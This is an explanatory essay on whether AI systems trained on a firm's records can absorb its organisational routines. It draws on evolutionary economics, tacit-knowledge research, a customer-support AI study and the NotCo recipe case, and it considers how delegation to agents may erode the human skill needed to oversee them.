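# Can AI systems absorb a firm's organisational routines, and what happens when they do

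## Organisational routines and the question AI raises

An organisational routine is a repeated, recognisable pattern of interdependent actions carried out by several people in an organisation, such as closing the month's accounts or settling an insurance claim. Evolutionary economists explain what firms do by the ways of working they have inherited, and they see routines as holding much of what a firm knows how to do. Companies now hand such work to AI systems, and they train the systems on the records employees left while doing it or give the systems those records to use. It is an open question whether the systems acquire the firm's ability along with its records, and what then happens to the people who used to do the work.

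### An invoice that does not match its order

Suppose a supplier bills a manufacturer for more than the purchase order allowed. A clerk in accounts payable notices the difference and holds the payment. She asks the warehouse whether the extra goods arrived. The supervisor finds them on the delivery note but remembers that the driver left some at another site. The buyer who placed the order knows that this supplier rounds up to full pallets, and that his predecessor agreed to this by telephone. The manager whose budget bears the cost approves the payment, or the buyer asks for a credit note. The clerk then releases the hold, sooner if the month is about to close.

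Under the company's written procedure for this, the clerk must compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record, and send any difference above a certain limit to the buyer. The procedure is correct but incomplete. It leaves out the telephone agreement, the second site, and how long this supplier will wait for its money before it stops delivering. Someone in the building knows each of these things, but no one knows them all. The accounting software records the dates, the amounts and who approved the payment, but probably not why.

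Real invoice handling is less orderly still. *The (N)Ever-Changing World* (Pentland, Haerem and Hillison, 2011) used data on invoice processing in four organisations to test two competing theories. One holds that a routine yields a few stable sequences of action and that odd sequences come from odd invoices, while the other predicts the opposite. The study treated each routine as a network of actions and fitted a first-order Markov model, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present step, then checked whether those chances held steady over time. The evidence favoured the second theory. The routines generated hundreds of unique sequences, and the patterns changed significantly within five months. A manual that set out even ten paths would have left out most of the sequences, though it might still have covered most of the invoices.

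### Nelson and Winter's account

Most later work on routines builds on the theory in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), in which the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm's knowledge of how to do things resides mainly in its routines.

Nelson and Winter began with individual skill, which they defined as the ability to carry out a smooth sequence of coordinated behaviour that usually works in its normal setting. A practised typist types "through" without thinking but has to slow down to type the same letters in reverse. In a skilled performance, each step sets off the next, and the performer makes most of the choices without noticing them. The performer also cannot fully explain how it is done. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. One of his examples is the swimmer, who stays afloat by keeping more air in the lungs than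 usual and generally does not know it. Nelson and Winter treated tacitness as a matter of degree, and also of the effort it takes to put knowledge into words. Much of what goes unsaid in a workplace could be said, but nobody has had enough reason to make that effort.

Routines, on this account, are the skills of an organisation. Each member has a repertoire of routines that he or she could perform in the right surroundings, and messages determine which of them the member performs at a given moment. A message can be an invoice in the post, a half-built car that reaches a station on the assembly line, or the clock on the last working day of the month. People who know their jobs know which routine to perform in response, and their performance becomes a message to somebody else. For example, a clerk's hold on a payment prompts the buyer to make an enquiry. Anyone can read an invoice, but learning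 how to respond to it takes time in that particular firm, where people speak what Nelson and Winter called "a dialect full of locally understood nouns".

For a routine to work, each person needs to know only their own job, and the jobs fit together because the people doing them have worked together before. Nelson and Winter concluded that a firm in routine operation does not need a complete written account of its methods. They added that such an account cannot exist, because much of the knowledge is tacit and scattered among the firm's members.

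How, then, does the firm keep its knowledge? Their answer was that organisations "remember by doing". The clerk and the buyer keep the link between message and response fresh by using it every week, whereas a skill that someone exercises briefly every year or two loses its smoothness and reliability. Firms also keep manuals, files and databases, and Nelson and Winter counted these as part of a firm's memory. They thought that records could not do the job alone, and that practice was often the cheaper store even where records were possible. A firm can run drills to keep a rarely used routine alive, but drills cost money and are poorer practice than the work itself. (The same book also describes routines as a truce between people with different interests, and as a target that managers try to hold to or copy.)

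Textbook economics, by contrast, treats the firm as a single rational actor, as Winter (2016) recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*. The firm chooses the most profitable of a known set of techniques, each a combination of inputs and the output they yield. When wages rise, it moves to a technique that uses less labour. Adding a second, identical plant with an identical workforce doubles the output. Nelson and Winter challenged this last idea with the case of a Hungarian factory that had a technique in the textbook sense but could not use it. In this case, which Polanyi had seen for himself, a new imported machine for blowing electric lamp bulbs failed for a whole year to produce one flawless bulb, while its exact counterpart was running successfully in Germany.

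In this theory, then, a firm chooses from a "narrow and idiosyncratic" set of techniques rather than freely among all of them. Most choices happen within the routines, without deliberation by senior managers. A firm can be excellent at its everyday work and helpless at a quite similar task, and its smooth running in familiar conditions is poor evidence of how it will cope with new ones.

Foss (2002), in *Bounded Rationality and Tacit Knowledge in the Organizational Capabilities Approach*, objected that Nelson and Winter used the word "routine" for too many things, from rules of thumb to incentives, and that they never built the concept up from the behaviour of individuals. The second objection matters more when AI systems do some of the work. When people did all of it, a routine could hardly outlive the skills of those who performed it, so discussing routines and skills together did little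 harm. An AI system may keep a routine such as invoice processing running while the people who once did it forget how.

### From routines to agents

A capability is what a firm can reliably do by combining its routines, such as launching a product or paying its suppliers correctly and on time. *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (Becker, Lazaric and colleagues, 2005) describes routines as the repositories of such capabilities. Operational data are the records that work leaves behind, including tickets, emails, transaction logs, corrections and the traces of AI agents. These data can reveal a lot about routines. *Comparing Organizational Routines as Recurrent Patterns of Action* (Haerem, Hillison and Pentland, 2010) draws on invoice processing in four Norwegian organisations to argue that patterns of action can support an empirical science of routines.

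An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Given the mismatched invoice, it might look up the order, write to the warehouse, assess the reply and release the payment. Delegation means handing a routine to an agent, so that people stop doing it or only approve the result. The definition includes approval because people who only approve the result no longer practise the work, and may not be checking it either. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which maps the risks of workplace agents, places 1,420 scenarios, 17.0 per cent of its collection, under the loss of decision and oversight ability. In these scenarios, workers stop questioning or independently judging what the agent produces. Because they are scenarios and not recorded incidents, the figure shows the range of the concern but is little guide to how often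 such loss occurs.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms, the worry about delegation becomes an argument that one can test a piece at a time:

1. A firm's records carry its routines.
2. An AI system built on those records acquires the capability.
3. Delegation ends the practice that kept human skill alive.
4. Without practice, and without newcomers who learn the work by doing it, the firm's human memory of the routine fades.
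5. Oversight and recovery need that memory.

The firm therefore becomes less able to oversee its agents and to recover from their errors. Oversight means people's ability to notice, judge, stop and correct what an agent does. Recovery means repairing the damage and restoring correct work after an agent fails or the firm withdraws it.

The claim that records carry routines is hard to reconcile with the theory that gave rise to the argument. If no complete written account of a firm's methods can exist, its files hold only pieces. In an illustration from BI Norwegian Business School (2026), a team loses a colleague who knew which files mattered for which decision, and in what order. All the information is still there, but someone who reassembles a planning document from it six months later gets two critical dependencies wrong. In software development, *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes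 an "institutional knowledge tax" on senior engineers, who have to supply by hand the context that agents cannot infer.

Yet a record, such as a log of ten thousand settled invoices, can be useful even if it does not explain how the work was done. It contains the responses of people who knew the job, and a system that learns from examples may find the regularities in them. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, make this point about expert work in general. Older automation needed somebody to state the rules, whereas machine learning extracts patterns that nobody can state. It stores them in a model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, and engineers can copy these from one machine to another. Nelson and Winter had already allowed, in a footnote, that a complex machine may embody what amounts to tacit knowledge, since it gets the job done and nobody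 can explain how.

Coordination is the harder case because it depended on the clerk, the buyer and the warehouse together. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) argues that teams of agents with titles such as "AI Product Manager" and "AI Developer" copy a company's hierarchy without its shared history. A human developer who remembers past decisions can object to an instruction that contradicts them, which an agent without that memory has no grounds to do.

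The theory offers more direct support for the fading of skill and memory. If firms remember by doing, they should forget when they stop, and a clerk gets no practice when an agent handles every mismatched invoice. Staff turnover makes this worse. According to Nelson and Winter, when the only person who holds some piece of knowledge leaves without warning, the successor has to learn it more or less from scratch, using whatever clues the predecessor left and some help from people in neighbouring jobs. Once agents do those jobs too, there may be nobody to ask. However, the theory concerns skills that lie idle and does not cover people who watch a machine do the work all day. How much skill they keep by watching is an empirical question.

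The link between memory and oversight goes back to a passage in Nelson and Winter about buying services. A customer who knows only the name of a service can safely buy it if the service is standard, the quality is easy to check and the seller is liable for defects. Where those conditions fail, and neither certification nor trust makes up for them, the customer needs to know something about how the work should be done. A firm that delegates to an agent is in that customer's position. A supplier will complain if the agent pays it too little but may say nothing if the agent pays it too much, and to find the overpayment somebody has to know what the right payment would have been.

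The conclusion holds whether the AI system has acquired all of the capability or only part of it. If the system has only part and the firm delegates anyway, the rest survives only in the staff and is lost when they forget it. If the system has all of it, the firm can still do the work, and errors may be so rare that weak oversight does little harm until conditions change. The claims about records and capability therefore mostly affect how much a firm stands to lose. Whether it loses control of the agents at all depends on the claims about practice, memory and oversight.

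Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, accepts the hopeful half of the argument. In June 2026, according to Irish Tech News, he called the learning loop that a company builds from its workflows and accumulated judgement "the new IP of the firm". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) accepts that extended use of AI degrades the abilities needed for oversight, and *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) extends the concern to a firm's memory and its training of successors. Most of the doubts concern the step from records to capability. *Hivemind* (2026) holds that AI memory captures only residues of tacit knowledge and cannot reach what a company knows collectively. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the recurring patterns in agents' work resemble routines but lack the human agency, memory and on-the-spot repair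 that real routines depend on.

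## What it would mean for a model to hold a routine

Whether the recurring patterns in agents' work amount to a firm's routines depends on what a routine does for the firm. Nelson and Winter described a routine as a memory, a truce and a target, and a model could fill one of these roles but not another.

### Memory of how to act

Nelson and Winter held that a firm remembers by doing, which leaves open how its members store what they remember. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, drew on psychology to propose that each person keeps their part of a routine in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things. Procedural memory works fast and largely without words, unlike declarative memory, which holds facts and events.

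They tested the idea with a card game, Target the Two. Two players share six cards: the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs. Each player holds one card that the partner cannot see. The other four lie on the board, two face up and two face down, and one of the face-up cards is on a space called the target. The players take turns swapping the card in their hand for one on the board, or passing, until the two of hearts is on the target. One player, the Colorkeeper, may swap with the target only if its colour stays the same, and the other, the Numberkeeper, only if its number does. The players may not talk, and they earn a joint reward that grows with speed and shrinks with unnecessary moves.

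The pairs' play developed the features of a routine. It grew faster and more reliable, the same sequences of moves recurred, and pairs occasionally used a sequence that did not suit the cards. Cohen and Bacdayan also had the players swap roles and changed the card to be placed to the two of clubs. Cohen (2012) looked back on this and related experiments in *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action* and named three properties that they had traced to procedural memory: fast action, slow decay and "inappropriate firing", in which people give a practised response to a situation that only resembles the usual one. One of his favourite illustrations is from the Cuban missile crisis, when Russian soldiers landing at Havana put on civilian clothes to avoid detection, as ordered, then formed neat ranks on the dock and marched away.

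Slow decay counts somewhat against the claim that employees forget routines after the firm delegates them, although a short laboratory game is weak evidence about years of disuse.

In *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*, Wollersheim and Heimeriks put 84 pairs through the same change of role and card. Some pairs coped better than others, and even in the weaker half some earned more than before. The researchers then merged the pairs into teams of four for an extended version of the game. Teams formed from the pairs that had adapted better coordinated more efficiently, chose more suitable sequences and acted more deliberately. Adjusting a routine therefore seems to take conscious thought as well as habit, and a system that copied only the habit would lack part of what a firm needs when conditions change.

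Each player also stores less than the whole routine. In *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, Egidi (1994) had 32 pairs play the same 40 hands. From one starting deal, some pairs finished in five moves and others took twelve or more. There were too many sequences of moves to memorise, and Egidi concluded that players instead learn a few personal rules that link a condition to an action. For example, when the three or four of hearts is on the target, the Colorkeeper hunts for the two of hearts, and the Numberkeeper puts it face up if he holds it. The routine results from both players' rules combined.

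Coordination is harder when the four of clubs is on the target, because there are two equally short ways to finish. The Colorkeeper can lay the two of clubs for the Numberkeeper to replace, or the Numberkeeper can lay the four of hearts for the Colorkeeper to replace. Each player has to work out the partner's choice from the partner's moves.

A model could hold rules of this kind. The card game would give it ideal material to learn them from, because the computer recorded every move and even the mouse movements. A firm's records, like those of the mismatched invoice, are much thinner. Someone might also be able to write the rules down. Egidi noted that the experiment could not show whether players were aware of the rules, so it does not establish that they are tacit.

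Routines also draw on knowing who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. Miller, Choi and Pentland (2012), in *Dynamics of Performing and Remembering Organizational Routines*, included it with procedural and declarative memory in a computer simulation of how routines form and adapt. A model can store a directory of who knows what, but an entry goes out of date when the person changes jobs and is useless once they leave the firm.

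### Truce between conflicting interests

The card players share one reward, so the game leaves out conflicting interests, which are a large part of working life. In the invoice example, the buyer wants to keep the supplier friendly, the manager whose budget bears the cost wants to pay less, and the clerk wants to close the month. Nelson and Winter argued that a routine also settles such conflicts, with many of the terms left unspoken. People do their part, expect others to do theirs, and don't press for more, because reopening the matter would cause trouble.

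There was little evidence on how these truces work until Zbaracki and Bergen (2010), in *When Truces Collapse*, studied how one manufacturing firm adjusted its prices. The sales and marketing groups interpreted the market differently. For minor price changes, the routine let both interpretations stand. A major change threatened the truce, and the groups' latent conflict over information and interests became open.

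If the firm had trained a model on its minor price changes, the model could have reproduced the steady pattern in the records, including any compromise between the two groups over the size of a typical change. But the records would have contained little evidence that the groups interpreted the market differently, or of what each would do when more was at stake.

A model can store the terms of a truce without being a party to it. According to *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, agents do not defend status or form informal coalitions. That might make an agent welcome as a referee, since it has no department to favour. But the truce lasts only as long as people on both sides tolerate the results, and somebody has to choose the agent's data and instructions. If the sales staff believe that marketing chose them, they have a new reason to contest the price.

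### Target for control and copying

Managers use a routine as a target when they compare this month's work with how it normally goes and correct any lapses. They also use it as a template when the firm opens a second office. Staff there can refer back to the routine in the first office on points that no document covers, which a rival firm trying to imitate it cannot do.

Engineers can copy a model's weights exactly, which is its clearest advantage, but they cannot copy the office around it. *Beyond Routines as Things* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of a computer hardware manufacturer, which found that people had to work to re-create routines when transferring them. An invoice agent copied to a second plant would initially respond in ways suited to the first plant's suppliers and warehouse.

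Control is harder. If an agent handles every invoice, its output gradually becomes the only evidence of how the firm handles invoices, and managers then have no baseline for noticing a slow drift. The model may embody the target when its training ends, but to control it after that, the firm needs a separate standard, such as past cases with agreed answers or people who still know what a correct settlement looks like.

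### The routine and its performances

A later line of research rejects the view that a routine is a thing a firm owns, which memory, truce and target all suggest. In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), Feldman and Pentland distinguished two aspects of a routine, using terms adapted from the sociologist Bruno Latour. The ostensive aspect is the routine in general, or what people mean by "how we match invoices". The performative aspect is what specific people do at specific times and places. Each aspect keeps changing the other. If the clerk starts ringing the warehouse before she writes to the buyer, and her colleagues do the same, the general idea of how to match an invoice changes too.

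This raises an objection to any plan for extracting a routine. A log holds traces of past performances and a manual holds someone's version of the general idea, but the routine exists only as long as people keep performing it. Feldman and colleagues compare it to the flight of a bird. They add that people often reflect on what they are doing and vary their actions to keep the result the same, so any stability is only "for now". In one of their examples, a handover between intensive care doctors, giving information out of the usual order can signal that the case needs a longer conversation. This signal could look like a mistake in a log of handovers.

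The objection is right about what records contain, but it does not show that absorption is impossible. A new clerk does not extract the routine either, but learns from files and colleagues until she can take part. Feldman and colleagues also count objects such as garbage trucks as participants in routines, so their theory allows for software that performs some of the steps. Not every routine demands much reflection, either. Feldman and colleagues treat the amount of effort as an empirical question, and Cohen, who traced routines to habit, accepted that habits can adapt to context. The objection does change the evidence one should look for, which is whether the routine keeps working with the model in it. Somebody has to check this again as conditions change.

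### Six tests of absorption

Six tests follow from the three roles and the objection. They apply to one routine in one firm at a time, and a system can pass some and fail others.

1. Ordinary cases done the firm's way. Give the system recent cases without their outcomes and compare its handling with that of experienced staff. The staff will not always agree among themselves, so the system should differ from them no more than they differ from one another.
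2. Exceptions handled as the firm would. The system has to notice that a case is unusual even when it looks ordinary. It then has to do what the firm's people would do, which may be to ask somebody.
3. Fit with other people's steps. The buyer and the warehouse should not have to chase, explain or redo more than they did before.
4. Survival when staff leave. Performance has to hold up after the people who used to do the work, and who still answer questions about it, have gone.
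5. Revision when the firm changes. Change a rule or a goal, as Cohen and Bacdayan did, and see how long the old responses persist. Responses that ought to stay the same should do so.
6. Acceptance by those affected. People with conflicting interests have to abide by the results, and Zbaracki and Bergen's case suggests that calm over small decisions is poor evidence about large ones.

A good score on ordinary cases does not predict a good score on exceptions. Cohen and Bacdayan linked the automatic responses that make routines fast and reliable to errors in situations the routines don't suit. Routines are also hard to revise, because they can outlast anyone's knowledge of why they began. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, described organisations as learning by turning inferences from their history into routines. A firm might hold every payment to a certain supplier for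 a week because of a fraud ten years ago. A system could copy the delay perfectly and have no way to tell when the reason for it had lapsed, though the same may be true of the staff.

The tests measure whether a system has absorbed a firm's routines, regardless of whether those routines are good, so a system that passes them all will have absorbed the bad ones too.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the tests to four things that might hold an invoice or customer-support routine. The robot is a program that follows fixed rules to work through the same screens a clerk uses.

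| Test | Procedures manual | Fixed-rule robot | Employee after six months | Model trained on ticket logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | Only with a competent reader | Yes, where the rules apply | Yes | Probably |
| Exceptions | Few | No | Many, often by asking | Those that resemble logged ones |
| Fit with others | Describes the handovers | If others adapt to it | Yes | Logs show only part of it |
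| Survival | The text survives, the practice may not | Until screens or rules change | No | Unknown while staff still help |
| Revision | Easy to edit, slower to change practice | Only if someone rewrites it | Yes | Needs new data or instructions |
| Acceptance | Often, as the official version | While the old terms still suit people | She is a party to the truce | Depends partly on who controls it |

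The manual is the weakest of the four as a memory because it doesn't perform the routine, but it may be the best as a target because everyone can compare practice with the same text.

Fixed rules have a different strength, which is that everyone can see where they stop applying. Ruissalo's *Transition to Human-AI Work* (2024) describes a large Finnish accounting firm that used such rules before it adopted AI. Staff set up automatic postings by hand, and only for invoices that reused exactly the same bookkeeping account and value-added tax (VAT) values. These rules covered little, and accountants entered the rest themselves.

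Even a competent employee may not pass all of these tests. After six months, a good clerk handles ordinary invoices, knows whom to ask about odd ones, and adjusts when the procedure changes. She may not yet have worked through a year-end. If the buyer and the warehouse supervisor both left, she would struggle, and if she left, her knowledge would go with her. She fails the survival test even though she can do her job, as Nelson and Winter's theory predicts, because each member of a firm needs to know only one part of the routine. It seems fair to hold a system that takes over one part to the same standard as the clerk, but a system that takes over the whole routine must also pass the survival test, because no colleagues remain to supply the rest.

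The Finnish firm also built something close to the model trained on logs. Its AI unit trained models on the firm's historical data to predict the account and VAT values for purchase invoices. When the system's confidence in a prediction fell below a set threshold, the invoice went on a list for an accountant to correct or confirm. Accountants could switch the system on or off for each client and each supplier. By late 2020, soon after a limited launch, the firm was using the system for about 100 client companies.

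Ruissalo's firm designed its system for ordinary cases and left the doubtful ones to people. The switch may have helped acceptance, although the accountants had no say in which tasks the firm chose for AI. The firm did not design the system to meet the survival test, since doubtful invoices still needed accountants who knew the answer. A 2026 agent can do more than fill in two values, so it can attempt exceptions that the Finnish system had to hand back.

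Even a capable model can miss steps that were left out of the log it was trained on. A support ticket may be marked "resolved" because a colleague put something right by phone, but a model trained on that ticket learns that the written reply was enough. While she is still there to fix such problems, the model's tickets keep turning out well. The firm can find out how much depends on her only by running the work without her for a while.

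## Whether machines can learn what workers cannot explain

A ticket log leaves out a colleague's phone call if nobody wrote it down. But it does capture some knowledge that workers can't put into words. A good support worker senses when to ask another question and when to offer a fix. The transcript shows each choice, but she might struggle to state the rule behind them. Polanyi described this as "we know more than we can tell", and for decades it limited what firms could automate.

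### From stated rules to examples

Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) recount in *The Economics of Generative AI* that the expert systems of the 1980s ran on long lists of "if…then" rules, which their builders obtained by interviewing specialists. The systems helped diagnose diseases and recommend loans, but they had limited commercial success. Interviews capture only what experts can put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins (2024) adds in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that such programs failed tests that required tacit knowledge, such as knowing when it is legitimate to break a rule.

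The case that machines can now get past this limit has three steps:

1. Skilled people leave traces of their choices in the records of their work.
2. A learning system needs examples of better and worse choices, and nobody has to say what makes them better.
3. Given enough examples, the system can therefore reproduce a skill that no one has articulated.

The second step depends on how neural networks learn. Collins describes a network that receives the pixels of a handwritten letter and first guesses at random which letter it is. Feedback confirms or rejects the guess, and the network adjusts its weights to make better guesses more likely. After many repetitions, it can recognise an A without a programmer having defined what an A looks like.

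In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) assume that AI can learn what workers cannot explain, an ability they treat as what sets it apart from enterprise software. Their economic model works out the consequences for firms and wages. We need other evidence to determine how far this ability extends in a real workplace.

### The customer-support study

Customer support by text chat is a good setting for studying this question, because firms keep the conversations and know how they ended. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support workers for a large American company that sells business software. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small-business owners in the United States. Sessions lasted about 40 minutes, mostly spent finding out what was wrong. The best workers asked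 more questions before they offered a solution.

The company gave some of these workers an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. An AI firm had trained it further on past chats, labelled with outcomes such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. The training gave more weight to the chats of top performers. The assistant suggested replies in real time and linked to the company's technical documents. Workers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The assistant made no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data.

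The rollout took place mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Only two trainers ran the introductory sessions, and the budget capped the number of users, so people in the same team got the tool at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare workers who had the tool with workers who had not yet received it or never did. They model a worker's monthly output as the sum of four effects: the worker's usual level, the month, the time spent in the job, and an extra amount if the worker had the tool, which is the estimate of the tool's effect.

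Workers solved 0.30 more problems per hour, a gain of 15 per cent. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter on average, and workers handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

Managers had chosen who got the tool first, which would inflate the estimate if they favoured their strongest staff. The researchers therefore ran a second analysis based on when the tool first reached each worker's team, and the estimated gain was larger. A pilot with about 50 workers, half of them chosen at random to get the tool, gave similar results, although the researchers had no data on the pilot's control group and had to compare the workers who got the tool with other staff.

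The tool's effects varied widely with skill and experience. Workers in the lowest fifth for skill solved 36 per cent more problems per hour. New workers who had the tool from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that took workers without it eight to ten months to reach. The most experienced and most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool passed on the practices of the best workers, who had little to gain from seeing their own methods again. Its suggestions may also have distracted them, or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

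If the tool passed on the practices of top performers, novices should have come to write more like them. The researchers converted the chats into numerical representations of their meaning and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. Without the tool, the similarity between high-skill and low-skill workers' chats stayed at about 0.55. With it, the score rose to 0.61, and the low-skill workers' writing changed more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since a change in what customers asked about would also alter the text. Workers who paste in the same suggestions will also write alike, even if they have learned nothing.

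Outages of the tool, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, help show whether workers had learned from its suggestions or had only been pasting them. During large outages, workers who had been using the tool still finished chats 15 to 25 per cent faster than before they first got it. Those who lost it a month after adopting it were little faster than before, but the gain was larger for those who lost it after three months. The gain appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who often ignored them.

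This suggests that some of the best workers' skill passed through the model to the novices without anyone writing it down. But outages were rare, the estimates are noisy, and customers may have brought different problems on those days. The researchers also knew only how long each chat lasted during an outage, and a short chat may have left the customer's problem unsolved.

The study supports the first two steps of the case well for this kind of work. A chat transcript contains nearly everything the worker did for the customer, and the engineers could train the system on the top performers' chats without being able to say what made them good. The gains also varied with the supply of examples. They were largest for moderately rare problems, which a given worker had seldom met but the training data still covered, and smaller for the rarest.

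The evidence only partly supports the third step. On average, workers adopted 38 per cent of the suggestions, so people were still deciding what suited the customer. The researchers also did not compare the tool with a version of GPT-3 that had never seen the company's chats. Some of the gain may have come from general fluency in English, which improved most among staff in the Philippines, or from quick links to the right document.

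The study is also about individual skill more than joint routines. Support staff worked alone, and the quality of one person's work did not directly affect anybody else's. The study's closest evidence on coordination is a fall of almost 25 per cent in customers' requests for a manager, from a base of about 6 per cent of chats. The researchers had no data on handovers to managers, so the finding concerns customers' confidence in the worker and does not show how well workers and managers handled cases together.

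*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar boundary in office work. In the first year after an AI tool's release, regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email (a 31 per cent drop) and finished documents somewhat faster. The time they spent in meetings did not change significantly. People could change how they handled email on their own, but they needed others to go along with changes to meetings. The tool was an early assistant for individuals, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can contact several colleagues and act on the replies.

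### Tacit machine knowledge and the green milk

In *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026) extend the case from the single worker to the firm. (Chatterji is the chief economist of OpenAI, which sells AI models to firms, though according to the paper OpenAI did not support the work.) They start from the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka's 1991 argument that companies innovate by turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge and back, in a spiral that draws in more and more of the organisation. AI adds what they call tacit machine knowledge, the patterns in a model that people can copy but cannot easily put into words.

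Their main example is NotCo, a company founded in 2015 to reproduce animal-based foods from plants. Its AI system, Giuseppe, searched ingredient data, chemical analyses, scientific papers and earlier recipes for combinations of plants that might resemble milk. One early recipe contained dill, and the milk came out green. Giuseppe had detected useful properties in the dill but had not accounted for its colour, which would have been obvious to anyone in the kitchen.

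NotCo responded by having its chefs and food scientists help train Giuseppe. They prepared the recipes it proposed, tasted and changed them, and recorded their judgements, which went back into the system. By 2021 more than twenty of them were testing over a hundred recipes a month. The recipe that worked included pineapple and cabbage, which the team would probably not have tried on its own.

From this case Chatterji and colleagues derive five movements of knowledge:

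- **Encoding** puts explicit knowledge into a machine. NotCo supplied Giuseppe with ingredient specifications, chemical measurements and old recipes.
- **Embedding** puts in part of people's tacit knowledge by way of their choices, ratings and corrections. The chefs did this each time they marked one recipe as better than another.
- **Extraction** turns what the machine has learned into something explicit that people can examine, such as a recipe with pineapple and cabbage.
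- **Assimilation** changes people's own tacit knowledge. A chef who keeps working with combinations she would never have considered begins to notice and expect different things.
- **Machine transfer** moves learned patterns from one system to another without anyone having to articulate them.

In the customer-support study, training on the top performers' chats was a form of embedding, and the faster chats during outages look like assimilation.

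Embedding matters most for whether an AI system can absorb a routine, and the green milk exposes a weakness in it. The first step of the case requires skilled choices to leave traces, but people leave no trace of what they all take for granted. Nobody at NotCo had needed to record that milk is not green, so the chefs' knowledge of this became visible only after Giuseppe made the mistake. A firm that relies on corrections may likewise discover its other unwritten assumptions one failure at a time. A current language model's training data will include the fact that milk is white, but not that a certain driver leaves part of a delivery at the manufacturer's second site.

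The NotCo case is only an illustration, drawn largely from press reports, patents and the company's own statements. It does not measure how much of the chefs' judgement Giuseppe retained, and the chefs were still there to catch its errors. Chatterji and colleagues do not suggest that NotCo could have done without the chefs. They write that models arrive in an organisation without its context or ideals, and that the company still has to provide the setting in which people and machines learn from each other.

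### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

How much a machine could take over from the chefs, or from the clerk in accounts payable, depends on why their knowledge is tacit. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins distinguishes three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and individuals draw on it by being members, as they do with the rules of their language.

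*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) retells Collins's best example of the relational kind, from his early research on scientists trying to build a new type of laser. Builders who worked from circuit diagrams naturally put a heavy component on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the component upside down, just above the electrode it fed. This kept the connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential. The habit worked even for people who did not know the reason, which was added to the written instructions only later.

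In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins argues that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". A single job usually involves all three. In the invoice example, knowledge of the telephone agreement about full pallets is relational, since the buyer would mention it if anyone asked. Knowing how far a supplier may stretch such an agreement before it counts as taking advantage is closer to collective knowledge, because it depends on the trade's changing sense of what is fair.

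Collins and Thorne return to a survey to show how experts acquire the collective kind. Collins had sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked their standard method. It came from a physics professor and looked professional, but the physicists decided not to pursue it. Some had never heard of the journal or the author, and some recognised the style of a crank. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements by talking in small groups of specialists, which language models are not part of. They allow that a model might pick up similar criteria from the written literature, but through statistics rather than a sense of what is relevant.

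This objection is partly about access, which a firm can improve by recording its meetings and calls and choosing which of them a model learns from. Collins has also partly softened his criticism of machines. He wrote in 2024 that neural networks undergo something much closer to human socialisation than the rule-based programs he used to criticise. Collins and Thorne can imagine a model placed among physicists and learning from their conversation, as Collins did for 45 years. They think it would still lack the general apprenticeship in physics that comes first, because people learn from talk in a structured order and models take in text haphazardly. Whether a different order of training would fix that is an open question, and they propose experiments on it.

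### The bread-machine dispute

Nonaka and his co-author Hirotaka Takeuchi described an older, simpler example of the same issue. Engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita were developing a home bread-making machine, but their first prototype made poor bread. A master baker could not tell them what was wrong, so a member of the team became his apprentice and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. In their account, the engineers then built his tacit knowledge into the machine.

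Ribeiro and Collins (2007), in *The Bread-Making Machine*, tested the claim by making bread with and without such a machine and comparing the actions involved. They distinguished two types of action. A person can reproduce a mimeomorphic action, such as a salute, by repeating the same movement. A polimorphic action, such as a greeting, has to change with the social situation, since words that please a friend may offend a stranger. Ribeiro and Collins found that the machine copied only the mechanical counterpart of a few of the baker's actions. The rest of its success depended on other people, whose help the master baker had not needed. They called the machine a "social prosthesis" that fits into a rearranged world.

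The story has other weaknesses. Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, points out that the taste of bread depends on the ingredients, the maturing of the dough and the baking, but not on the kneading. If the problem was taste, the engineers probably solved it by accident while changing other things, but if it was the kneading, the twist may well have mattered. Either way, Gourlay argues, the engineers redesigned the task so that a machine could do it, rather than transferring the baker's knowledge.

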